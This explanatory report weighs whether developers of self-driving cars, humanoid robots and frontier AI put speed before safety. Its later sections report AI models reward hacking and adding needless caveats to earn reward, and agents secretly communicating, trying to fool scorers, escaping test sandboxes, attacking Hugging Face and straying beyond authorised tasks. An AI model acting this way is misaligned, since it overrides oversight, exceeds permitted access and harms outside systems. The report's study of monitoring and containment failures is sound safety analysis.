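
Waymo runs similar cars and has avoided such a scandal, so its record can help to show whether these failures were typical. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that over this distance they had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death.

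Waymo's researchers reach these figures by estimating how often human drivers crash per mile on surface streets (not motorways) in the areas where its cars operate. They multiply this rate by the distance the cars have driven and compare the result with the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than expected. If that is a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three.

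Because a count of three is small enough to be affected by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but luck alone cannot explain it. The figures are much less informative about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have only three or four fatal crashes in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

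The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kristofer Kusano and others at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

Waymo still has an interest in the result when its studies are peer reviewed, and the result depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, for example, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate. If they raise it too far, Waymo looks safer than it is. Comparisons of serious crashes are less prone to this error because few serious crashes go unreported.

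Insurance claims provide a check. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for damaged property and 92% fewer for injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% against newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so Waymo's advantage does not come simply from comparing new cars with old ones. However, some of the same Waymo researchers worked on both studies, so this check is only partly independent.

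*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes that self-driving cars and human drivers have, using reports from every company that must file them. It doesn't use mileage figures, so it cannot show which crash more often, but its results agree with Kusano's finding that Waymo's cars do especially well at intersections.

A low crash rate is good evidence that a car is safe but weaker evidence that its maker has a good safety culture. Waymo's response to known faults is better evidence of its culture, and its record is mixed. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck minutes apart. Waymo changed its software and later recalled 444 vehicles. A robotaxi recall mostly means formally reporting the defect and updating the code.

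Waymo found its cars' behaviour around school buses harder to correct. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district then reported about 20 violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but the company kept its service running. Waymo issued a recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own investigation in January 2026.

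Waymo may have reasoned that its cars were still safer overall than the drivers who would replace them. That is a respectable argument if its crash figures are right. But the argument also suited Waymo, which would have lost business by pausing, and Waymo was asking Austin's parents to accept a risk they had specifically objected to.

### A lawsuit against Tesla

The evidence about Uber and Cruise comes from investigations, but a recent complaint against Tesla is so far only an allegation. Javier Medrano managed a fleet of Tesla test cars in Houston, in which safety operators supervised the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* notes that he left in 2025, before Tesla launched its driverless robotaxi service in Houston. In a lawsuit that became public in July 2026, he says Tesla dismissed him for complaining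 about safety.

Medrano claims that he went from managing 15 operators, the most Tesla's policy allowed per manager, to managing 38, who worked in shifts around the clock. In the early hours of 30 March 2025, another vehicle sideswiped one of the test cars. Medrano was on call but too exhausted to remember the conversation, according to BGR's *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*. Tesla dismissed him on 1 May.

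According to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, he also alleges that Tesla trained operators to wait until the last possible moment before intervening so that it could collect more data. If true, this would be the more serious charge, because Tesla would have deliberately reduced the time its operators had to prevent a crash. Some delay is unavoidable in testing, because an operator who takes over at the first doubt never finds out what the software would have done. The court would therefore have to consider how late Tesla told operators to intervene.

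Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, says Engadget asked Tesla for comment but reports no answer. Medrano wants his job back and compensation, so he has an interest in making the fleet sound dangerous. Shift rosters and messages to his superiors could confirm or refute much of his account. An initial hearing is due on 19 November 2026.

Even if Medrano's numbers are accurate, the staffing ratio alone would not prove much. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, about one for every 16, which is close to the limit he says Tesla set, and those supervisors still failed to look at the recordings.

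### The same technology in different companies

Official investigations cannot show how common bad safety cultures are, because investigators choose companies where something has already gone wrong. A firm that cut its crews but was lucky enough to avoid a crash would not be investigated. Comparisons between companies are more useful, but there are few.

Uber and Waymo drew on researchers with similar training but made different decisions, which suggests that recklessness is not a general trait of roboticists. Uber started its self-driving laboratory in 2015 partly by hiring dozens of researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, which had also supplied early leaders of the Google project that became Waymo. Uber's managers had more reason to hurry because the company was trying to catch up, while Waymo's parent company was rich and had started work on self-driving cars six years earlier.

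*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco and appears to show a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars. Both companies had the same state regulators, so regulation cannot explain the difference, but their software or when and where the cars drove might. Each company had also covered only about a million miles or less, and most crashes in such counts are minor.

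The comparison between Arizona and California suggests that regulation matters too, mostly because it gives officials permits they can withdraw. California's permit system did not stop Cruise from withholding information, but it allowed the state to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road when officials learned what had happened. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing only eight days after Herzberg's death, but the state had never examined Uber's plans for supervising its operators.

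Uber's own changes are the best evidence that how a company is organised affects safety, because Uber became more careful within nine months while working on the same technology. The changes included a procedure for any employee to report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Before the crash, engineers who worried about leaving one person alone in the car apparently had no such procedure, so the company's decisions don't show how many of them were worried.

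## Are humanoid robot makers putting speed before safety?

Companies are selling humanoid robots before anyone has finished a safety standard for machines that must balance to stay upright. Engineers can assess a robot's hazards without a dedicated standard, and at least one large customer has kept its humanoids behind barriers, so selling early does not prove recklessness. A more serious accusation comes from a former head of product safety at Figure AI, a leading American maker, who says the company ignored his warnings and then dismissed him. Figure denies this, and most of the evidence so far is his own account.

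### Why a humanoid is hard to stop

Cutting the power to a malfunctioning factory robot arm usually makes it safe, because its base is fixed and brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance to stay upright, so if its motors lose power, it can fall on anyone nearby.

Figure's current model, the Figure 03, is 172 cm tall and weighs 61 kg, according to CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy*. Suppose that it topples like a rigid pole with its feet as the hinge. When its head has fallen to a height h, the head is moving at

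v = √(3g(L − h))

where L is the robot's height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second. If it struck a child one metre tall on the way down, it would be moving at about 4.6 metres per second, nearly four times the robot's top walking speed, with the equivalent of about 20 kg behind it. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land less hard, but an engineer still can't treat loss of power as a safe state.

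One alternative is to make the robot kneel or sit before it switches off. The computer, battery and leg motors then have to keep working throughout the emergency, even if one of them caused it. Balance therefore becomes a safety function, and engineers have to show that it will hardly ever fail.

An upright robot can also hurt people by walking into them. The Figure 03 weighs 61 kg and can walk at 1.2 metres per second. As a rough comparison, the ISO/TS 15066 formula for factory arms that work beside people would limit contact with a person's chest to about 0.36 metres per second if the robot's whole mass were moving. The comparison is a little unfair, since a person of the same weight who bumped into someone at walking pace would also exceed the limit. But people usually see each other coming, and padding on a robot would lower the force.

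### A standard for factories, due in 2028

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard will apply to humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

In the original proposal, ISO explained why existing standards were not enough. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. ISO also noted that companies were already using these machines.

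By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on before later rounds of voting. Novanta, a robot parts supplier with a seat on the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025 (*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, 2026). If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear in about July 2028. A parallel European version has been under way since January 2026, according to the project list of DIN, the German standards body (*prEN ISO 25785-1*).

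The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, will follow. Until then, a factory that buys a humanoid will have no dedicated standard for installing it.

The IEEE had already set up a study group on humanoids in June 2024, led by Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another standards body. Prather said standards organisations used to wait until a robot reached the market, but with humanoids "we really don't have time to wait", according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024).

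Writers of safety standards can evidently be too optimistic about dates as well. The IEEE study group planned to report in May 2025. The Robot Report, a trade publication, estimated at the time that humanoids would need at least 18 to 30 months to meet the necessary standards. The group's report came out that September (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*), and ISO's timetable runs well past the estimate.

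The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) is a plan for future standards and sets no requirements. It covers the risks specific to humanoids, how to classify the robots, their stability and their interaction with people. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather says the group wants new tests of how well a robot keeps its balance and how it behaves when it falls. Such tests would help buyers compare robots, much as crash tests help them compare cars.

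Robots are normally sold before a safety standard for them exists. ISO published its first safety standard for industrial robots in 1992, 13 years after a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant, and a committee would struggle to write good tests for machines that nobody had used. Until there is a standard, makers can follow the general risk assessment method for machinery. A company that sells humanoids in 2026 without a dedicated standard may be behaving responsibly, but the lack of a standard does not excuse failing to carry out a risk assessment.

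### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer who had worked for Amazon, sued Figure in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says that in his first week at the company he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He also says the only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

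Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel says that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, at first approved his safety plan, though they told him they disliked written product requirements. That would be odd for a maker of heavy machinery, because testers need written requirements to test a machine against. Early in 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock did not attend.

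Gruendel's meetings with Adcock on safety went from weekly to quarterly, according to Futurism. Gruendel prepared a safety plan that Figure showed to two prospective investors. In *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Thubron reports Gruendel's claim that Figure "gutted" this plan in the same month it closed a large investment round. Gruendel says he had warned executives that weakening the plan could look fraudulent.

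In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the previous model, the Figure 02, could hit. He says it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the pain threshold, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If he took the pain threshold to be 280 newtons, the limit for a brief blow to the chest or hand, the force was about 5,600 newtons.

The Figure 02's strength alone is weak evidence of carelessness, although the claim that it could fracture a skull made the headlines. Many factory arms could kill a person, and their owners make them safe by keeping people away. It matters more whether employees stood within reach of the Figure 02 and what would have stopped it from hitting them. On the first question, Gruendel says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door.

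He says he tried to have an emergency stop added to protect employees who worked near the robots, and that the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. He also alleges that someone removed a safety feature because of how it looked. An emergency stop might have made a robot fall, but that would probably be safer for a nearby employee than letting the robot keep throwing punches. If these allegations are true, they are better evidence of inaction than the impact tests are, because the company knew of a remedy and dropped it.

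*Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, reports that Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, and gave a "change in direction" as the reason. After he sued, a Figure spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods it would "thoroughly discredit in court".

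Figure's two explanations are compatible, since a manager may soften the reason for a dismissal. But the second is hard to reconcile with the pay rise of $10,000 a year that Gruendel says he received the day after the impact tests, with a message praising his "continued growth and impact". His performance, or his managers' opinion of it, would have had to worsen in less than two months.

The rise is also a problem for Gruendel, who says he had been warning executives for months before it. If so, the company was still rewarding him after many of his complaints, and his case depends mostly on what he wrote in the last few weeks. According to Mike Kalil's blog post about the case, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel publicly praised Figure's approach to battery safety in June 2025. Employees often promote their employer's work, so the praise does not refute his account, but it suggests that Figure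 took at least one hazard seriously.

A verdict might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so Gruendel could win even if he had misjudged the risk. State law also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. But Figure could win by proving that he did his job badly, even if all his warnings were correct. Internal test results and messages would be much better evidence of how safe the robots were than the verdict.

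The case did not visibly slow Figure down. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion in September 2025, the month of the dismissal. A year later, CzechCrunch still described the claims as accusations that Figure rejects. A former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI has brought a similar claim about a chatbot (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

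### How fast the makers want to grow

Figure's forecasts help explain why its managers might have been impatient. According to Thubron, the company expects to have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, with revenue of $9 billion. Its rival 1X sells a home robot called NEO.

| Company and market | Plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, all uses | More than 200,000 robots by 2029 | About 740 operating by the end of June |
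| Figure, homes | Lease for about $600 a month, later a sale price below $20,000 | Trials in 30 homes, no public sales by September |
| 1X, homes | US deliveries from 2026, other countries from 2027 | Pre-orders at $20,000, or $499 a month |

Figure's numbers come from the company, and its count of 740 robots does not separate those at customers' sites from those on its own premises. By the end of April 2026, Figure was making about one robot an hour. If it kept up that rate day and night until the end of 2029, it would make about 32,000 more, roughly a sixth of the 200,000 it forecasts. To meet that forecast, it would have to expand production greatly, and much of the expansion would have to happen before ISO's standard is due.

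1X's plans for homes are also well ahead of what its robots can do alone. Market Business News reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder tasks. A human supervisor may prevent some accidents, but also creates an ethical risk, because a stranger can see inside the house.

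Figure tested its robots' latest control software, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco that the robots had never entered. In 420 trials they completed the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. They made the bed in 67% of attempts, folded towels in 62% and tidied toys in 40%, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*.

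These results measure usefulness, not safety. A robot could make a bed perfectly after nearly knocking someone over on the way to it. A buyer would also want to know how often the robots fell, how often they touched a person and how hard.

The home trials also make the accusation of haste less clear-cut. Adcock was asking about homes in early 2025, but by September 2026 Figure still had not put a home robot on general sale. The company may have waited because of the danger, or because few people would pay for a robot that fails to pick up the toys in six attempts out of ten. Either reason would explain the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of concern for safety.

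Figure has at least added foam and textile coverings to the Figure 03 to reduce the risk of pinching someone, according to Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA*. Safety engineers try design changes like this before warnings, but padding would do much less to protect a person from a falling 61 kg robot.

### Barriers at BMW

The carmaker BMW took a more traditional approach to safety when it tried out the Figure 02 robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It used additional safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News's summary of BMW's account of the pilot. Over ten months the robot placed more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding.

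If people stay outside the barrier, a falling humanoid mainly damages equipment, so a company can safely use one before the standard is ready. But the humanoid then loses one of its main selling points, the ability to work in spaces designed for people. Somebody will also have to go inside the barrier when a part jams, as with older robots. BMW's decision is better evidence about BMW than about Figure, because a car factory has decades of experience with dangerous machines and its own legal duties to its workers.

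The pilot lasted about 1,250 operating hours. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, that would show with 95% confidence only that dangerous failures occurred less than once per about 420 hours. The 2011 factory standard required a safety function to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Running day and night, a fleet of 740 robots could in under six months complete the three million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the factory rate. This is a reasonable argument for putting many robots to work behind barriers. However, Figure released new versions of its control software in January and September 2026, and each major change makes the hours run under the old version weaker evidence.

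The argument also depends on someone recording the failures. American injury records had no separate code for robots when Layne searched them for deaths, so an injury from a humanoid could easily go unnoticed among other machine accidents. The public knows about the blow to the refrigerator only because Gruendel sued, and he says Figure had no system for tracking near misses. If he is right, a low number of reported incidents is poor evidence that the robots are safe.

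### When a language model runs the robot

A robot that balances perfectly and limits its force could still cause harm by misinterpreting a situation or following a bad instruction. This danger has grown as companies have begun using large AI models to interpret requests and choose actions. In his complaint, Gruendel lists the unpredictability of the AI in Figure's robots among his worries about using them in homes.

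Researchers at Google DeepMind, which also develops AI models for robots, built the ASIMOV benchmark to test this kind of judgement (Sermanet et al., 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). They used hospital reports of human injuries and images of real places to generate undesirable situations, then compared models' and people's judgements of what a robot should do. They also gave the models a "constitution", a written set of rules for the robot's behaviour, and had software draft and amend the rules.

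With the best of these constitutions, the models agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by humans or with no rules. Some of the disagreements may have been harmless, such as when a model was more cautious than people. The test also concentrates on awkward situations, so the result does not imply that a robot would make a bad decision in one of every six ordinary tasks. The project is still evidence against the charge of silence, because a company with a commercial interest in these robots published a way to measure their failings.

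Hundt and colleagues (2025) were more critical in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave several leading language models tasks a robot might face, such as choosing a facial expression for a person or deciding whom to rescue, and varied the descriptions of the people involved. The models discriminated, for example by labelling people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied".

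In a second set of tests, Hundt's group asked the models about harmful instructions in ordinary language. The models accepted some dangerous, violent or illegal instructions, including ones to take away people's mobility aids. The group concluded that these models were not safe to use in general-purpose robots.

An early version of this paper appeared in June 2024, and newer models may refuse more of the instructions than the ones it tested. The models answered in text and did not move a robot. A commercial robot might have other software that blocks a dangerous movement, but if the model accepts a harmful plan, one of the protections against it is gone.

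Neither study supports relying on a language model as the main safeguard. Engineers could not accept an 84% success rate from an emergency stop, and they have no established way to show that a model fails less than once in a million hours. They can use a simpler control system below the model to limit speed and force, so that the robot cannot hit hard whatever the model outputs. Those limits would not prevent harm that takes little force, such as taking away a person's crutches.

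## Do AI laboratories act on their own warnings?

Frontier AI laboratories talk about the dangers of their products more than any other developers, so they are a good test of whether stated concern changes conduct. It sometimes did in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American laboratories, stopped valuable work because they thought it unsafe. But most of their pauses followed an incident and lasted days or weeks, and by July four large laboratories had weakened or dropped their promises to stop.

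### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a laboratory's own policy on what to do as its models become more dangerous. It sets a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, and the steps the laboratory must take if the model has.

OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

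OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in both.

The duty took effect before testing was complete. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that the model was above the threshold. On 1 September it confirmed that the model was above it. The framework worked in this case, since OpenAI acted without waiting for proof.

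In the same September announcement, however, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but that only a small group would have access to its most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged its own safeguards. A firm that installs factory robots also assesses its own work, but it must follow force limits that somebody else set. No such number exists for how far a laboratory must reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

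A laboratory can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*. The framework came to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026 and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but it does not have to stop anything if it misses one.

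The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned the "red lines" at which they had promised to halt development, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

### What the laboratories held back

A laboratory that had dropped a pledge to pause could still choose to do so. The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic held back work. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

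| Date in 2026 | What the laboratory held back | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training | Signs of reward hacking | Training resumed from an earlier copy of the model |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Ended after about a month |
| July to August | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Break-in at Hugging Face, and early results for Astra | Ended after two weeks |
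| July to August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and some reinforcement learning | Its models had reached real computer systems | Tests and most training resumed by 31 August |
| August | OpenAI stopped Astra work that fell short of new controls | Capability tests | Astra released in September |
| August | OpenAI held its largest planned training run | Same as for its two-week pause | Run restarted on 28 August |
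| September | OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised task | GPT-6.2 Astra released by mid-November |

Of these pauses in training or testing, only the pause in work on Astra was not made in response to an incident. OpenAI had learned only weeks earlier, however, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this may have made it more cautious. The other three decisions not made in response to an incident were Anthropic's rollback in February, its freeze in April and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

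Anthropic's two early decisions are good evidence of foresight. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in February staff noticed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, addressing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the training tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them. But a model that cheats is a worse product, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to act. It published this account in August, when it needed to show that it had been careful before its own incidents.

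The companies also put considerable computing power and staff into safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams paused most new features. Some of this work would have made sense even for a company with no interest in public safety, because it also protects valuable models from theft.

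OpenAI's pauses may have been too short. About three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy route that agents could use undetected by its monitors. But the August repairs had evidently left serious gaps, so OpenAI had been overconfident about them.

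### Unwatched tests

The summer's incidents show that both companies made a similar misjudgement. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

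Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, because an outside company's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in separate tests, two involving an OpenAI model and most of the rest involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in those tests, so closing a connection left open by mistake would not have prevented its actions.

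Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training and on the models its own staff used, which it considered the riskiest activities. Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked evaluations in its work on containment, especially those that other organisations ran. Both companies had paid less attention to tests, although testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Their engineers probably cared about safety, since they had built so much monitoring elsewhere, but they had misjudged where the danger was.

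Anthropic was also slow to notice. Its earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, as the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, noted in a letter to the company. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office argues that nothing suggests Anthropic would otherwise have found the incidents. If so, OpenAI's disclosure helped a competitor discover a hazard, as a reporting system is meant to do.

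Some failures were more ordinary. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, so it was not silent about the problem. Uber similarly recorded its test-car operators but did not watch the recordings. A safeguard that nobody checks can give a company false confidence.

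Tests before release still can't be relied on to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI later had to shelve Astra's next version because it strayed outside its authorised task. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own audits before release had not pointed to misbehaviour as serious as its models later showed.

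### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Outsiders know so much about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let three of them investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

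OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked for two months, but the investigation focused on one week. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account or its plans to prevent a repeat. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

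The investigators wrote that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern had influenced some of their editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The concern does not seem to have made them reassuring. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

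There were also too many records for anyone to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

The NTSB could investigate Uber's fatal crash without being invited, but no agency has that role for AI. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that even reporting AI incidents is voluntary. A company can therefore choose when to tell the governments concerned, and one disclosure to the Australian government came late.

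### A lawsuit against xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot about their failures. Elon Musk's xAI publishes less, and the most detailed account of its attitude to safety comes from a dismissed employee. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

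Kim says that Musk told the company to test its models properly, but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports that, according to the complaint, Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. Ba left xAI in February 2026.

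If Kim's account is true, a manager clearly put performance before safety, and a chief executive's stated concern may have little influence lower in the company. But the court has not yet tested his claims, and Kim is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about AI risks. His case would be stronger if xAI's records confirmed his claim that Ba dismissed him just before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

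### How outsiders grade the laboratories

The most widely reported ratings of company safety practice are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six groups: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Grades run from A, worth 4 points, to F, worth 0.

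None of the nine companies graded in the 2026 AI Safety Index scored above a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Meta received a D+, while xAI and two other companies failed. No company got an A in any of the six categories, and the reviewers judged all nine to be failing on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI as capable as people.

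These grades are based largely on published policies, research and disclosures, so they partly measure how much a company reveals. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. One of them, the French company Mistral, objected that the index does not suit developers who let anyone download their models. The institute also campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI and wants its grades to pressure companies. It published the grades on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so they do not reflect the summer's failures or the pauses that followed.

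In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a newer rating, of the models themselves, that covers 17 benchmarks, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. On reward hacking, the cheating rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents.

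OpenAI and Anthropic rank ahead of xAI in both ratings. The ratings can't show that either company is careful enough, since both companies' models had attacked real systems that same summer.

### Does stopping alone achieve anything?

The laboratories' main argument against a long halt is that if one company stopped alone, less careful competitors would overtake it and build the same dangerous systems. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between putting safety before speed within one company, which it says it does, and slowing the whole field, which would take an agreement between companies and governments.

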